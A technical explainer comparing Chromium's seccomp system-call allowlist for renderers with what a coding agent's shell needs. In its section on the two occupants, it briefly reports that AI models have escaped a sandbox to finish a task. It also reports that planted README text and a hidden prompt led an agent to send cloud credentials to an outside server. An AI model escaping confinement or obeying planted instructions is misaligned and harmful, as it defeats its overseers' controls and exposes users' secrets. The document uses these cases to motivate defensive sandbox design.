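# Why tight system-call allowlists fit a browser renderer but not a coding agent's shell

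## What is a system-call filter, and what is it meant to confine?

A sandbox is a set of restrictions that an operating system enforces on a running program, so that the program can do less than the user who started it. Web browsers run the code of web pages in a sandbox. Coding agents, in which a language model edits code and runs shell commands on a developer's machine, can also sandbox the commands they start. On Linux, a sandbox can include a system-call filter, a small program that the kernel runs each time a confined process makes a system call, or request to the kernel. Chromium, the open-source browser that Google Chrome is built on, uses a filter to limit its page-handling processes to a short list of system calls. Coding agents rely mainly on rules about files and network hosts.

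### System calls

A program can do arithmetic on its own, but it cannot touch a disk, a network card or another process. For that it has to ask the kernel, the core of the operating system, and each such request is a system call. The Linux man-pages' *syscalls(2)*, part of the reference manual for Linux programmers, lists several hundred of them. Suppose a program reads a short text file. Its source code may contain a single line for this, which turns into four requests:

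```
openat(AT_FDCWD, "notes.txt", O_RDONLY)   = 3
read(3, buffer, 4096)                     = 512
read(3, buffer, 4096)                     = 0
close(3)                                  = 0
```

The first call passes the file's name and specifies read access. The kernel looks up the path starting from the current directory, checks whether this user may read the file, and returns 3, a file descriptor that the process uses to refer to the open file in later calls. The first `read` copies 512 bytes into the program's memory, the second returns 0 because there is nothing left to read, and `close` releases the descriptor.

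The kernel checks file permissions at `openat`. It does not repeat the check at each later `read` or `write`, as Salaün notes in *Landlock* (2026), the kernel's guide to the access-control feature of that name. A process can therefore read a file it had no right to open if another process opened the file and passed it the descriptor.

Programmers usually make system calls through wrapper functions in the C library, and a wrapper's name doesn't always match the call it makes. For example, `open()` in glibc, the usual C library on Linux, used to make the `open` call but has made `openat` since version 2.26. Anyone who writes a filter therefore has to list the calls that reach the kernel rather than the function names in the source code.

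### How a seccomp filter works

Linux's filtering mechanism is called seccomp, short for "secure computing". Its strict mode allows a thread only four calls (`read`, `write`, `_exit` and `sigreturn`) and kills it for making any other, which suits a program that only does calculations. Filter mode, added in Linux 3.5, lets a process supply its own rules as a program in BPF, a simple instruction set originally designed for filtering network packets. A BPF filter has no loops and at most 4,096 instructions, so it is guaranteed to finish.

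Once a filter is in place, the kernel runs it at every system call. According to the Linux man-pages' *seccomp(2)*, the filter receives a small read-only record with the call's number, a code for the processor architecture, the address of the instruction that made the call, and up to six arguments as raw 64-bit values. On an ordinary 64-bit PC, `write` is number 1 and `execve`, which starts a new program, is number 59. Other architectures number their calls differently, and some kernels accept more than one numbering on the same machine, so a sound filter checks the architecture before the number.

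The raw values give the filter limited information. For `read(3, buffer, 4096)`, it gets 3, a memory address and 4096. For `openat`, it gets the address of the file's name but cannot read the name stored there.

The filter then returns an action, and the kernel carries it out. These are the possible actions, from the strictest to the most lenient:

| Action | What the kernel does |
|---|---|
| Kill process | Ends the whole process without executing the call |
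| Kill thread | Ends only the thread that made the call |
| Trap | Skips the call and sends the thread a signal, which the program can handle in its own code |
| Error | Skips the call and returns an error number of the filter's choosing |
| Notify | Forwards the call to a supervisor process, which decides what to do with it |
| Trace | Informs an attached debugger, which can skip or change the call |
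| Log | Records the call, then executes it |
| Allow | Executes the call |

The manual page includes a test program that installs a filter to make one chosen system call return an error, then tries to start `whoami`, which prints the user's name. If that call is `execve`, `whoami` never starts. If it is `write`, `whoami` starts but prints nothing. If it is `preadv`, which `whoami` does not use, `whoami` prints the name as usual.

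In the `write` case, the test program installed the filter before `whoami` started, and the filter still applied afterwards. A filter stays in force when a process calls `execve` to run a new program, and child processes inherit it. A filter on a shell therefore also applies to the compiler the shell starts and to the linker the compiler starts.

A process can install more filters if its existing ones allow the system call that does this. The kernel runs every filter at each system call and applies the strictest result, so a later filter can only add restrictions.

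### The "no new privileges" flag

Filter inheritance also creates a danger when a program gains rights as it starts. A "setuid" program, for example, runs with the rights of the file's owner, often the administrator, no matter who launches it. If a user installed a filter that made the call for dropping those rights report success without doing anything, and then started such a program, the program would keep the owner's rights in code that its programmers expected to run without them.

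Linux prevents this with a flag called `no_new_privs`, which an unprivileged process must set before the kernel will accept a filter. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *No New Privileges Flag*, children inherit the flag, it persists across `execve`, and no process can unset it. While the flag is set, starting a program cannot give a process privileges it lacked before, so the setuid bit on a file has no effect. `sudo` therefore does not work inside a sandbox that sets this flag, because it is a setuid program.

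### Allowlists and denylists

An allowlist permits what it names and refuses the rest. This one would serve a program that works only on files already open:

```
allow   read, write, close
allow   exit_group
refuse  everything else
```

A denylist refuses what it names and permits the rest:

```
refuse  ptrace
refuse  mount
allow   everything else
```

(`ptrace` lets one process inspect and control another, and `mount` attaches a filesystem.)

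If someone writing a denylist forgets a dangerous call, the call goes through unnoticed, whereas an allowlist blocks any call left off it. A denylist also becomes incomplete as the kernel gains new calls. Linux 5.6, for example, added `openat2`, a third way to open a file by name, which a denylist written the year before would not include. The Linux man-pages strongly recommend allowlists, partly for this reason.

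If an allowlist omits a call that a legitimate program needs, the program breaks, perhaps only in a rarely used feature that no test reached. When glibc switched from `open` to `openat`, an allowlist that named only `open` would have stopped programs from opening files, even though their own code hadn't changed. Chromium's *The Linux Sandbox*, a guide for the browser's developers, says that writing a filter requires "an exhaustive list of syscalls" that the confined code could make, including code that other people wrote. Chromium's developers describe that list as difficult to produce even for one application whose source they have, and nearly all the code that a shell runs was written by other people.

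### Other means of confinement

Filters are one tool among several, and four others matter for browsers and coding agents.

A namespace gives a group of processes its own view of a system-wide resource, such as the mounted filesystems, the network interfaces or the list of running processes. According to the Linux man-pages' *namespaces(7)*, only processes in the group can see changes made inside the namespace.

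Bubblewrap is a Linux tool that starts a command in a new, empty filesystem namespace. The caller chooses which directories to add and whether each is read-only or writable. Bubblewrap comes without a policy, and according to its README, the level of protection depends entirely on the arguments the caller passes.

Landlock is a Linux feature that lets a process without special privileges limit itself and its future children to certain file hierarchies and TCP ports. Salaün explains that the process can later add more limits but cannot lift those already in force.

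Seatbelt, the macOS sandbox, applies a written profile to a process and its children. The sample profile in Chromium's notes on its Mac sandbox has both rules for reading files under a given path and rules for individual system calls, so Seatbelt alone handles restrictions that Linux splits among several mechanisms.

### The two occupants

A renderer is the browser process that parses and runs the content of web pages. Those pages can come from anyone, and the software that handles them is large enough to contain exploitable bugs. A malicious page that triggers one can make the renderer run the attacker's machine code. Chromium's *Linux Sandboxing* describes renderers as "likely to be compromised". Once a renderer is compromised, the attacker will use it to try any system call that might help.

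When a coding agent's shell goes wrong, the shell, git and the compiler are usually working as designed, but they are carrying out an instruction that nobody should have given. *How we contain Claude across products*, an engineering report from Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code, lists several sources of such instructions. One is the model itself, which may misread a situation or find an unforeseen route to its goal. Anthropic reports that Claude models have escaped a sandbox to complete a task. Another is text that somebody planted where the model will read it, such as the README of a public repository. The model mistakes the text for part of its task and runs the commands it contains.

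Developers routinely install other people's code with tools such as npm, the package manager for JavaScript, and a package can run a script of its author's choosing during installation. If the author is malicious, the agent's process tree (the shell's command and every process it starts, directly or indirectly) contains hostile code, just as a hijacked renderer does. Agents therefore face deliberate attacks as well as honest mistakes. But most of the harm a misdirected shell can do to its owner requires no exploit. In an internal exercise at Anthropic, an employee pasted in a prompt that looked like routine work but had a request for cloud credentials hidden among its steps. Claude Code read the credentials and sent them to an outside server in 24 of 25 runs.

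### The two jobs of a sandbox

A bug-free kernel would not have helped in those 24 runs, because the kernel is supposed to read files and open connections when a user's program requests it. The first of a sandbox's two jobs is to protect the user's data, which means controlling which files a process may read or change and which hosts it may reach.

A system-call filter is also meant to shrink the kernel attack surface, the part of the kernel's code that a confined process can reach and whose bugs it could exploit. The kernel enforces every file permission and namespace, so an attacker who gains control of it through a bug bypasses all of them, including any limits on which directories the process can read.

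*Introducing Chrome's next-generation Linux sandbox* (2012), a post by one of the sandbox's developers from when Chrome first adopted seccomp filters, describes this distinction as one between "access control semantics" and "attack surface reduction". Its example is a program that can move data through a pipe either with `read` and `write` or with the more specialised call `vmsplice`. The same bytes arrive at the same place either way, so the choice makes no difference to the user's data. But it may make a good deal of difference to the kernel's security, because the calls run different kernel code, and one may be easier to exploit than the other.

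Seccomp mainly does the second job, protecting the kernel. The Linux kernel documentation's *Seccomp BPF (SECure COMPuting with filters)* states that "System call filtering isn't a sandbox". Its purpose is to minimise the kernel surface that a process can reach, and developers should combine it with other mechanisms for the rest. Chromium uses namespaces as a first layer to cut renderers off from files and the network, and a filter as a second layer to protect the kernel. Bubblewrap's namespaces and Landlock's path rules do the first job. A command inside them can still make nearly every system call that Linux offers unless someone adds a filter.

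A filter that blocks `openat` and its relatives also protects the user's files, because the process can't open any of them. This works for a program that never needs to open files itself. But a compiler has to open source files and headers by name, and a filter that allows this also lets it open the developer's private keys with the same call.

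## Which system calls may a Chromium renderer make, and why can the list stay short?

On a 64-bit Linux PC, a Chromium renderer may make about a hundred of the kernel's several hundred system calls. None of the allowed calls opens a file by name, connects to a server or starts a program. The renderer can still display web pages because other browser processes open files and connections for it.

### Three layers of rules

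Chromium's developers write the policy as C++ code that takes a system call's number and returns an action. A library then turns this code into the BPF program that the kernel runs.

A renderer's policy has three layers. Chromium's *bpf_renderer_policy_linux.cc* (2013) contains the rules specific to renderers. Any call without a rule there passes to Chromium's *bpf_base_policy_linux.cc* (2013), which has one rule of its own. Calls that neither file covers pass to a baseline policy that Chromium (2013) applies to several kinds of process. Developers still edit these 2013 files, so the rules given below for the first two layers are those of version 139, from August 2025.

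A renderer crashes if it makes a system call that no layer covers. The filter returns the "trap" action, which raises the signal SIGSYS. Chromium's handler for that signal crashes the process on purpose and leaves details for a crash report. For example, the newer call `openat2` is in none of the baseline's groups, so a renderer that tried it would crash.

### What the baseline allows

In Chromium's *syscall sets* (2013), the developers sort Linux's system calls into named groups. The baseline allows some of these groups whole, whatever the arguments. On a 64-bit PC they contain 58 calls:

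| Purpose | Calls | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Managing the process's own memory | 5 | `brk`, `munmap` |
| Sleeping and yielding the processor | 3 | `nanosleep`, `sched_yield` |
| Waiting for events | 7 | `epoll_wait`, `eventfd2` |
| Reading, writing and polling open descriptors | 12 | `read`, `write`, `recvmsg` |
| Other work on open descriptors | 7 | `close`, `dup`, `fstat` |
| Reading the time | 2 | `gettimeofday`, `time` |
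| Exiting, and waiting for child processes | 4 | `exit_group`, `wait4` |
| Handling signals | 5 | `rt_sigaction`, `rt_sigreturn` |
| Looking up process, user and group identities | 12 | `getpid`, `getuid` |
| Resuming an interrupted call | 1 | `restart_syscall` |

Most of these calls affect only the process itself or a descriptor it already holds, so a renderer cannot use them to access a file that has not been opened for it.

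The group of calls for direct filesystem access contains those that would reach new files, including `open`, `openat`, `rename`, `unlink` and `mkdir`. It also contains `execve`, which takes the path of the program to start. A separate group of network calls contains `socket`, `connect`, `bind`, `listen` and `accept`. The baseline refuses both groups with the error EPERM, "operation not permitted", and the renderer keeps running. If a library looks for an optional configuration file, it can handle the refusal like any other missing permission.

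The baseline policy crashes a renderer that makes a call no working renderer should attempt, such as `ptrace`, `mount` or `init_module`, which loads code into the kernel. A comment by the developers suggests that some of these calls should also return an error instead of causing a crash, once someone has reviewed them.

### What the renderer policy adds

The renderer policy allows twelve further calls with any arguments, although the baseline already covers two of them (`uname` and `ftruncate`). Of the other ten, `fsync` and `fdatasync` flush an open file to disk, `pwrite64` writes to an open file at a chosen position, and `mremap` resizes a block of memory. The rest return information about the system or deal with resource limits and scheduling priorities.

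The comments explain several of these exceptions. `setrlimit` is allowed because Chromium adjusts the renderer's address-space limit when a page uses WebAssembly, a format for compiled code in web pages. The developers considered this safe because a process can't raise the upper limit again once Chromium has lowered it. `clock_getres`, which reports a clock's precision, is allowed for V8, Chromium's JavaScript engine.

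`ioctl` needed more care. Programs use it to send requests to device drivers and other parts of the kernel, and a number in its second argument identifies the request. A rule that allowed `ioctl` outright would open up a great deal of kernel code with one entry. Chromium allows three requests on desktop Linux:

- `TCGETS` reads a terminal's settings.
- `FIONREAD` reports how many bytes are waiting to be read.
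- A synchronisation request coordinates access to memory that the processor shares with a device such as a graphics card.

Any other request crashes the process. Android's renderers need a larger set, so Android has its own rule.

### Checks on arguments

The filter allows about thirty calls, including `ioctl`, only with certain arguments. The checks are in Chromium's *syscall parameters restrictions* (2013), and they work because the values they test are plain numbers, which a seccomp filter can read.

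`clone` shows why such checks are useful. Linux uses this call to start both threads and processes, and the flags in its first argument determine which one the caller gets. A renderer needs threads, but it shouldn't start processes, so the filter compares the flags:

```
exactly the nine flags glibc uses for a thread   allow
flags for a new process (fork or vfork style)    refuse with EPERM
anything else                                    crash
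```

`socketpair` creates two connected sockets. Chromium's processes communicate through local sockets, so the filter allows the call if its first argument specifies a local socket and crashes the renderer otherwise.

For `mmap`, which maps memory into the process, the filter accepts eight flags, but not those for huge pages or for filling the memory in advance. For `mprotect`, which changes what a process may do with a block of memory, it accepts the three ordinary permissions (read, write and execute) and rejects what the developers call "weird undocumented flags". It has to allow execute because V8 compiles JavaScript into machine code while the page runs. The rules therefore limit the kernel code that an attacker's machine code can reach, but don't stop that machine code from running inside the renderer.

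The remaining checks let a renderer send signals only to itself and read eight named clocks. It may use `fcntl` to change some settings of an open descriptor, but not to set the flag for direct disk access, one of those the developers say have "a history of trouble". It may use `setsockopt` to set only one socket option.

### Refusals that libraries can work around

The filter has to block some calls even though they would give the renderer no new abilities, often because it can't check their arguments. If a common library uses such a call, crashing the process would break the browser, so Chromium returns an error that leads the library to try an older method.

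| Call | What it does | Error | What happens next |
|---|---|---|---|
| `sendfile` | Copies data between descriptors inside the kernel | EPERM | The program can use `read` and `write` |
| `clone3` | Starts a thread or process | ENOSYS | The C library uses `clone` |
| `statx` | Reports a file's size, dates and other details | ENOSYS for the basic set of details, otherwise EPERM | glibc uses an older call |
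| `pidfd_open` | Returns a descriptor for a process | ENOSYS | The program behaves as it would on an older kernel |

A kernel returns ENOSYS ("function not implemented") for a system call it doesn't have. C libraries also have to run on old kernels, so they already contain code to handle this error.

`clone3` does the same job as `clone` but takes its flags in a block of memory. The filter receives only the block's address, so it can't distinguish a request for a thread from a request for a process. It therefore makes `clone3` fail with ENOSYS, and the C library retries with `clone`, which passes the flags in an argument that the filter can read.

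Some C libraries call `newfstatat` when a program asks for `fstat`, the permitted call that gives details of an open file. The filter traps `newfstatat`, and Chromium's signal handler turns it back into `fstat`. The handler runs inside the renderer, so it can read memory that the filter cannot. The filter still applies to every call the handler makes.

### Counting the calls

Chromium doesn't publish a total, but it is possible to work one out by following each layer of the policy for a 64-bit PC and counting every call that can reach the kernel:

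| Where the rule is | Any arguments | Certain arguments only |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline, whole groups | 58 | 0 |
| Baseline, individual calls | 5 | 26 |
| Middle layer | 1 | 0 |
| Renderer policy, excluding repeats | 10 | 3 |
| **Total** | **74** | **29** |

That makes 103 calls. The five individual baseline calls that need no check are `uname`, `rseq`, `pkey_free`, `mincore` and `memfd_create`. The middle layer's one rule allows `set_robust_list`, which supports locks between threads. The 26 baseline calls with checks are:

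```
threads, settings    clone  futex  fcntl  prctl  getrandom
memory               mmap  mprotect  pkey_mprotect  madvise  pkey_alloc
signals              kill  tgkill  rt_tgsigqueueinfo
clocks               clock_gettime  clock_nanosleep
scheduling           getpriority  setpriority  sched_getaffinity
                     sched_getparam  sched_getscheduler  sched_setscheduler
sockets              socketpair  getsockopt  setsockopt  sendmsg  sendto
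```

The renderer policy adds `ioctl`, `clock_getres` and `prlimit64`.

The total could be off by a few calls. The renderer policy and the middle layer come from version 139, but the baseline and the list of groups come from other revisions that don't match exactly. The baseline refers to a group of socket calls that is missing from the list, and the total leaves that group out. According to a comment in the list, `sendmsg` and `sendto` need checks on their flags, so both are in the right-hand column. The total also excludes `newfstatat`, because the handler replaces it.

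The number of allowed calls is also only a rough measure of the kernel attack surface. `getpid` returns a single number, while `futex`, which threads use to wait for one another, has many operations and a lot of code behind it. The developers write next to the `futex` group that "there is attack surface here" and that the calls are difficult to restrict. They allow only the operations that Chromium's threads use.

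### The namespaces beneath the filter

Before a renderer handles any page, Chromium puts it in its own namespaces. Chromium's guide to the Linux sandbox explains how this works when a small setuid helper program uses administrator rights to create the namespaces.

The helper first sets up new process and network namespaces, in which the renderer can't see other processes or access the network directly. It then removes the renderer's access to the filesystem. Linux lets a privileged process change which directory it treats as the root, the top of the directory tree. The helper starts a second process that shares this setting with the renderer, and the second process changes the root to a directory that ends up empty and read-only. The change also applies to the renderer, so it can't reach any file by path. Finally, the helper drops its administrator rights and goes back to running as the ordinary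 user.

So even if a renderer got `openat` or `connect` past the filter, it would have no files to open and no network to connect to. According to the guide, support for the helper's measures varies by kernel version, and newer kernels give better protection.

### How files and connections reach a renderer

Web pages constantly use files and network traffic, but a renderer can open neither files nor network connections, so something else has to supply them. Lixin Jiang (2023), in *How does chromium renderer access filesystem on linux?*, asked Chromium's security mailing list about this after reading the policy. Matt Denton, a Google engineer who works on the sandbox, replied that a renderer either already holds descriptors when Chromium creates it or receives them later from another process through Mojo, Chromium's system for messages between processes.

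For a file that the renderer needs while it is running, the steps are:

1. Code in the renderer sends a Mojo request to the browser process, the main Chromium process, which has the user's ordinary access to files.
2. The browser process decides whether to grant the request and opens the file.
3. It sends the descriptor through a local socket.
4. The kernel adds the open file to the renderer's own table of descriptors, usually under a different number.
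5. The renderer uses the file with `read` or `pwrite64`.

The filter handles only socket messages and operations on open descriptors. Another process, which has the file's name and can check it, determines which file to open. Denton said that it "has to be this way" because a seccomp filter can't allow or deny calls based on file paths.

Programmers have to make this replacement themselves. An ordinary `open` will fail in renderer code, so a programmer who wants a file has to write the Mojo request. Even small tasks can need help from outside the renderer. Chromium's *sandbox ipc linux*, part of the browser process, creates shared memory and converts times to local time when sandboxed processes request it. The C library usually does that conversion by reading the time-zone file, which a renderer can't open.

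### Why the list can stay short

A renderer's system-call filter has to suit only one program. Web pages vary widely, but their JavaScript can't make system calls itself. V8 and the rest of the renderer make the calls needed to run it, and those calls are much the same for every page, so a new website doesn't require a change to the filter. If a new browser feature needs a forbidden call, Chromium's developers can change the feature instead of allowing the call, because they control its source code.

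The renderer doesn't start other programs either. Refusing `fork` and `execve` is part of the protection, and it also limits how much code the list has to cover. If a renderer could start a second program, that program would inherit the filter, and the list would have to include every call it makes. A program usually needs several calls just to start, because it opens its shared libraries by name. A compiler under the renderer's filter would therefore fail before it read any source code. A renderer avoids this stage because Chromium creates it as a copy of a process that has already loaded its libraries.

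Tests help the developers find the calls that belong on the list, and Chromium's guide recommends good test coverage "which runs under the sandbox". With the filter on, a test fails if the code makes a forbidden call that the test would otherwise miss, so the developer can change the code or the policy before users see the problem.

Crash reports catch some of the calls that tests miss. When the signal handler ends a process, it stores information about the forbidden call with the report. The handler code has separate crash functions for `clone`, `prctl`, `ioctl`, `kill` and `futex`, which makes it easier to see which rule was involved. The strict default depends on this information, because without it a crash caused by an overlooked call would look like any other. It also helps that the user loses only a page and can reload it while the rest of the browser keeps running.

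### Keeping the list current

The allowlist still needs upkeep, because updates to the C library and other system software can change the calls a renderer makes.

One case is `rseq`, which registers a feature that lets a thread update data belonging to one processor without taking a lock. Newer versions of glibc register it automatically. Chromium's developers considered switching the feature off, but they could do so only immediately before an `execve`, and they weren't sure how shared libraries would react if it disappeared later, so they allowed the call.

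The filter needed edits for `clone3` and `statx` because a C library began using each new call for a task that renderers had always been allowed to do. A filter that crashed on `clone3` would have stopped renderers from creating threads, so the developers added the ENOSYS refusal. They note that a signal handler has no safe call to substitute for `statx`, so they refused it with ENOSYS too.

The list can also depend on the system's C library. Chromium checks for the exact flags that glibc passes to `clone`. Alpine Linux uses a smaller library, musl, so its *musl-sandbox.patch*, an old modification to Chromium, replaces the exact comparison with a set of required flags and a set of optional ones. The policy also works around a bug in Ubuntu's glibc, which sometimes passes a meaningless operation to `futex`. Chromium returns an error in that case instead of crashing.

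A call missing from an allowlist can do more damage outside the renderer. For security, developers of ChromeOS, Google's operating system for laptops, changed their version of glibc to call `fstatfs` whenever a program loaded a shared library. On some devices, the policy for the GPU process, which handles graphics, didn't allow that call. Those devices could not reach the login screen, according to Chromium's *linux sandbox*, the note that accompanied the fix.

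Chromium's developers are still adjusting the sandbox rules. A recent log of 100 changes to the sandbox code, across all operating systems, covers about four months. In that time, they allowed another `fcntl` command on Linux and another request to `arch_prctl`, a call for processor-specific settings. They also tightened rules, for instance by rejecting an obsolete form of `mmap` on 32-bit PCs.

### Other processes in Chromium

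If an allowlist can be short only when a process runs one known program and leaves files and network connections to other processes, then processes that don't meet these conditions should need broader rules. Chromium's network service is a good test because it opens the connections that renderers may not.

In version 139, Chromium's *bpf_network_policy_linux.cc* (2017) allows `connect`, `bind`, `listen` and `accept`, all of which the renderer's filter refuses. It allows `socket` for ordinary internet traffic and for local communication. It also permits 28 `setsockopt` options, while the renderer's filter permits one. Some of the 28 are allowed because library code needs them. For example, glibc's host name lookup function needs to turn on a particular kind of error reporting.

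The network service also works with files, including databases. When it makes a call such as `open`, the filter traps the call and Chromium's handler passes the path to a broker, a separate process with more access. The broker opens the file if its rules permit. The code requesting the file can make the call as usual.

Chromium can also run the network service without most of these restrictions. The detailed filter depends on a feature setting, and when the setting is off, the policy allows every call that doesn't go to the broker. The setting may only be a precaution for introducing the filter gradually, but the renderer policy has no equivalent.

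In Jiang's thread, Denton explained why renderers don't also use a broker. Chromium's utility processes, which do supporting jobs for the browser, often contain other people's code. Some of it arrives as finished libraries, such as the one for the PulseAudio sound system, which Chromium's developers can't rewrite to send Mojo requests. The broker lets those libraries call `open` as usual. Renderer code is mostly Chromium's own, and it has to use Mojo anyway on Windows, where Chromium can't redirect `open` automatically.

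The GPU process has the same difficulty because it relies on prebuilt graphics libraries. After the trouble with `fstatfs`, the developers collected the exceptions for that call in one place and allowed it unconditionally in the GPU policy, according to *Linux sandbox*, Chromium's note on a later change. The renderer policy still doesn't allow it.

These policies support the explanation, with one qualification. The network service needed additional system calls because it does a different job, whereas a process with a broker can open more files without the kernel executing the process's own `open` call. The broker expands what the process can do much more than it expands the kernel's attack surface.

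### Firefox's filter

Firefox's content processes handle web pages, as Chromium's renderers do, and its filters also crash a process that makes an unexpected call. But the filter code that Firefox's process types share includes a broker for many more file operations. A process with access to the broker can make ordinary calls to open, inspect, rename or delete a file, create a directory, or read a link. The filter traps each call, and the broker decides whether to carry it out.

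The code handles network calls in a similar way. If a program requests an internet socket, the handler returns an error indicating that the system doesn't support that kind of address. If it requests a local socket, the handler returns a placeholder. When the program tries to connect, the broker makes the connection and the handler replaces the placeholder with the real socket. Mozilla's developers explain that libraries for X11, the traditional Linux display system, look up network addresses even for a local connection, and that old network code for video calls still runs in content processes.

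Firefox's content process and Chromium's renderer do the same job, but how wide a filter each needs also depends on how much of its code is still written to open resources directly. Chromium's developers changed most of that code to request descriptors instead, while Mozilla supports more of the original calls through a broker. Each brokered call needs special handling, and the support has gaps. Firefox's `openat` handler, for instance, doesn't support paths relative to an open directory, which programs use to keep working in the same directory even if someone renames it.

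### Chromium's interest in Landlock

Chromium's guide says the browser doesn't currently use Landlock, "but we'd like to", and mentions a planned Landlock policy for the GPU process. Such a policy could let the process open its graphics libraries by name while blocking its access to the user's documents.

On Android, the work has gone further than the guide suggests. Android has its own system-call allowlist, and the calls that set up Landlock had to be added to it first. According to *Allow Landlock Syscalls*, a copy of that change in the Android-based system OmniROM, Chrome's GPU processes check whether Landlock is available and use it under some conditions. Chromium's log also records a recent change to an Android Landlock policy for the GPU process, made in the same weeks as that process's first seccomp filter on Android.

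## What do compilers, package managers, git and test runners ask of the kernel?

A coding agent's shell mainly starts other programs, which a renderer never does. These programs open files by name, and many start further programs. Four everyday commands illustrate the system calls involved.

### Four ordinary commands

`git commit` records a project's current state in git, a version-control system. The shell creates a child process and runs git in it. Git looks for a `.git` directory in the current directory and then in each directory above it. It reads configuration files in `.git` and in the user's home directory. It stores new data as files under `.git/objects`, and writes each file under a temporary name before giving it its final name, so that no other process finds a half-written object.

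Git also has to stop two commands from changing the same file at once. Before it updates the index, its list of tracked files, it creates `index.lock` with a flag that makes the call fail if the file already exists. It then writes the new index there and renames it over the old one. Git's lock is an ordinary file, so a filter that blocks creating or renaming files also breaks git's locking.

A git commit can start several other programs. Git may open a text editor for the message or start GnuPG to sign the commit, and GnuPG connects to a background process through a local socket. Git also runs any hooks, which are programs a developer has set to run at certain points in git's work. A pre-commit hook often starts a code formatter or the project's tests.

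A C build often starts with `make`, which compares file modification times and runs a command for each out-of-date output. If the command is `gcc`, it starts the compiler itself, an assembler and a linker as separate processes, which usually pass results through temporary files. The compiler opens each header by name, often after trying several directories. The linker writes the finished program and marks it executable.

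Cargo, Rust's build tool, downloads missing libraries from a registry and runs the compiler, `rustc`, on each one. It uses the `flock` call to lock its output directory against other builds. If a library has a build script, Cargo compiles the script and runs it before compiling the library. Some libraries contain procedural macros, code that `rustc` loads and runs inside its own process to generate more code.

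`npm install` runs in Node.js, which executes JavaScript outside a browser. It looks up the registry's address, connects to it and downloads packages into a cache. It then unpacks them into a directory called `node_modules`, creating many files and directories, and adds symbolic links to the commands they provide. If a dependency is in a git repository, npm starts git to fetch it. If its settings permit, npm also runs each package's install scripts in a shell. A package with parts written in C may use its script to start Python, `make` and a compiler, so one `npm install` can need everything a C build needs.

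`pytest`, a widely used Python test runner, searches the project's directories for tests. Python then opens each module that the tests import and usually saves a compiled copy, again by writing a temporary file and renaming it. The other system calls depend on what the tests do. A test of a web server may open a listening socket on the developer's machine and connect to it. A test of a database application may start a database server, with its own processes and shared memory. Add-ons that rerun tests after each edit watch directories for changes, using the `inotify` calls on Linux.

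### `git status` under the renderer's policy

`git status` lists the files that have changed since the last commit. It contacts no server and runs no commit hooks, so it should be one of the easier commands to confine. Suppose someone applies the renderer's filter to a running shell, and the user then types git's full path so that the shell doesn't have to search for the program.

The table follows the command through the rules in Chromium's *baseline policy* (2013) and its supporting files. Under those rules the command ends at the first row, so each later row assumes that someone has added the calls above it to the allowlist.

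| Step | Call | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The shell creates a child process | `clone`, with flags for a new process | EPERM |
| The child starts git | `execve` | EPERM |
| The loader, which prepares git to run, checks for an optional settings file | `access` | EPERM, and the loader carries on |
| The loader opens git's shared libraries | `openat` | EPERM |
| Start-up code sets up git's main thread | `set_tid_address`, among others | Crash |
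| Git asks for its current directory | `getcwd` | EPERM |
| Git checks whether each tracked file has changed | `newfstatat` | Trap, which kills git |
| Git lists directories to find untracked files | `getdents64` | EPERM |
| Git saves an updated index | `rename` | EPERM |

The older calls `fork` and `vfork` also fail with EPERM, and a C library that tries to create a child process with `clone3` falls back to `clone`, so that fails too. When Chromium's developers added the rule for `clone3`, they wrote that checking the flags is "essential to preventing sandboxed processes from starting other processes".

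Even if the filter let an interactive shell create a child process, the child would crash before it reached `execve`. An interactive shell uses `setpgid` to put each command in its own process group, so that the user can stop or resume it as a unit. Chromium includes `setpgid` in a set of system calls that crash the calling process.

In a renderer, Chromium's signal handler deals with the trap on `newfstatat`. But when a process starts a new program, Linux keeps the filter and discards the old program's signal handlers. Git would therefore inherit the trap without a handler, and the signal would kill it. Some versions of glibc also call `newfstatat` while loading shared libraries, and with those versions the signal would kill git before its own code started.

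For `git status` to work, the allowlist has to let the shell create processes and start programs, and let those programs open, inspect, list and rename files by name. Unlike a renderer, git has no other process to do this work for it.

### Code that doesn't exist yet

A developer could trace all four commands and add the missing system calls to the filter. The filter would still be incomplete, because some of the code these commands run did not exist when the developer traced them.

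A coding agent may write a test or compile a program and run it seconds later. Packages can include build and install scripts, which their authors can change in the next release, and git hooks vary from project to project. Any of this code can make system calls that the developer never saw.

Web pages also bring new code to run, but their JavaScript can't make system calls directly. Node.js uses the same JavaScript engine, V8, but gives scripts functions for opening files, connecting to servers and starting programs. It can also load add-ons compiled to machine code, which can make any system call directly.

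This is harder because programs started from the shell inherit its filter. The filter must therefore allow every call needed by git, the compiler, npm, the tests, the shell itself and any other program that they start. The compiler can then connect to servers because npm needs to, and git can create shared memory because a test database does.

A wrapper could give the compiler a narrower filter as it starts, but somebody would first have to identify the compiler and work out what it needs. If a test needs a call that the shell's filter blocks, nothing can restore it, because filters can only add restrictions. The shell's filter therefore has to allow for commands that the model hasn't yet chosen.

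Filter errors are also harder to fix than in Chromium, whose developers control both the renderer and its filter. When an install script fails under an agent's filter, the script's author probably doesn't know the filter exists. The filter's author may never hear of the failure, and the user sees only that the package won't install.

### How many calls a whole system needs

In *A Study of Modern Linux API Usage and Compatibility*, Tsai, Jain and colleagues (2016) measured which system calls are needed across all the programs in a Linux distribution. They wanted to help developers of new operating systems decide which Linux calls to support first. Their results also apply to filters, because blocking a call affects a program in much the same way as not supporting it.

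They analysed the compiled programs and shared libraries in all 30,976 packages in the repository for Ubuntu 15.04, a Linux distribution released in 2015. They disassembled each program, found the instructions that make system calls and traced which of them the program could reach, including through libraries. They counted a package as needing whatever any of its programs needed. They then weighted the packages using survey data on what people had installed on over 2.9 million machines.

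Linux had 320 system calls on 64-bit PCs at the time. Of these, 224 were necessary on every installation, meaning that at least one installed program could make the call. Another 33 were necessary on more than a tenth of installations. Eighteen were not used by any program in the repository.

Not every package needs all 224, so the researchers also estimated how much software would work with a smaller number. They added calls in order of importance and calculated the share of packages on a typical installation that would run:

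| System calls supported | Share of packages that would work |
|---|---|
| 40 | 1.12% |
| 81 | 10.68% |
| 145 | 50.09% |
| 202 | 90.61% |
| 272 | 100% |

A list of 125 calls supported 25% of the packages. A list of about a hundred, like the renderer's, would therefore have supported less than a quarter, even if its author had chosen the calls for that purpose. The renderer's actual list would support far fewer packages because it includes neither `openat` nor `execve`.

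One or two missing system calls can break many packages. Tsai and colleagues estimated that only 0.42% of packages would work on Graphene, a partial reimplementation of Linux that supported 143 calls. Adding two process-scheduling calls would have raised the share to 21.1%. The measure is strict because it counts a package as broken if it depends on a broken package, but a developer who installs software faces the same dependencies.

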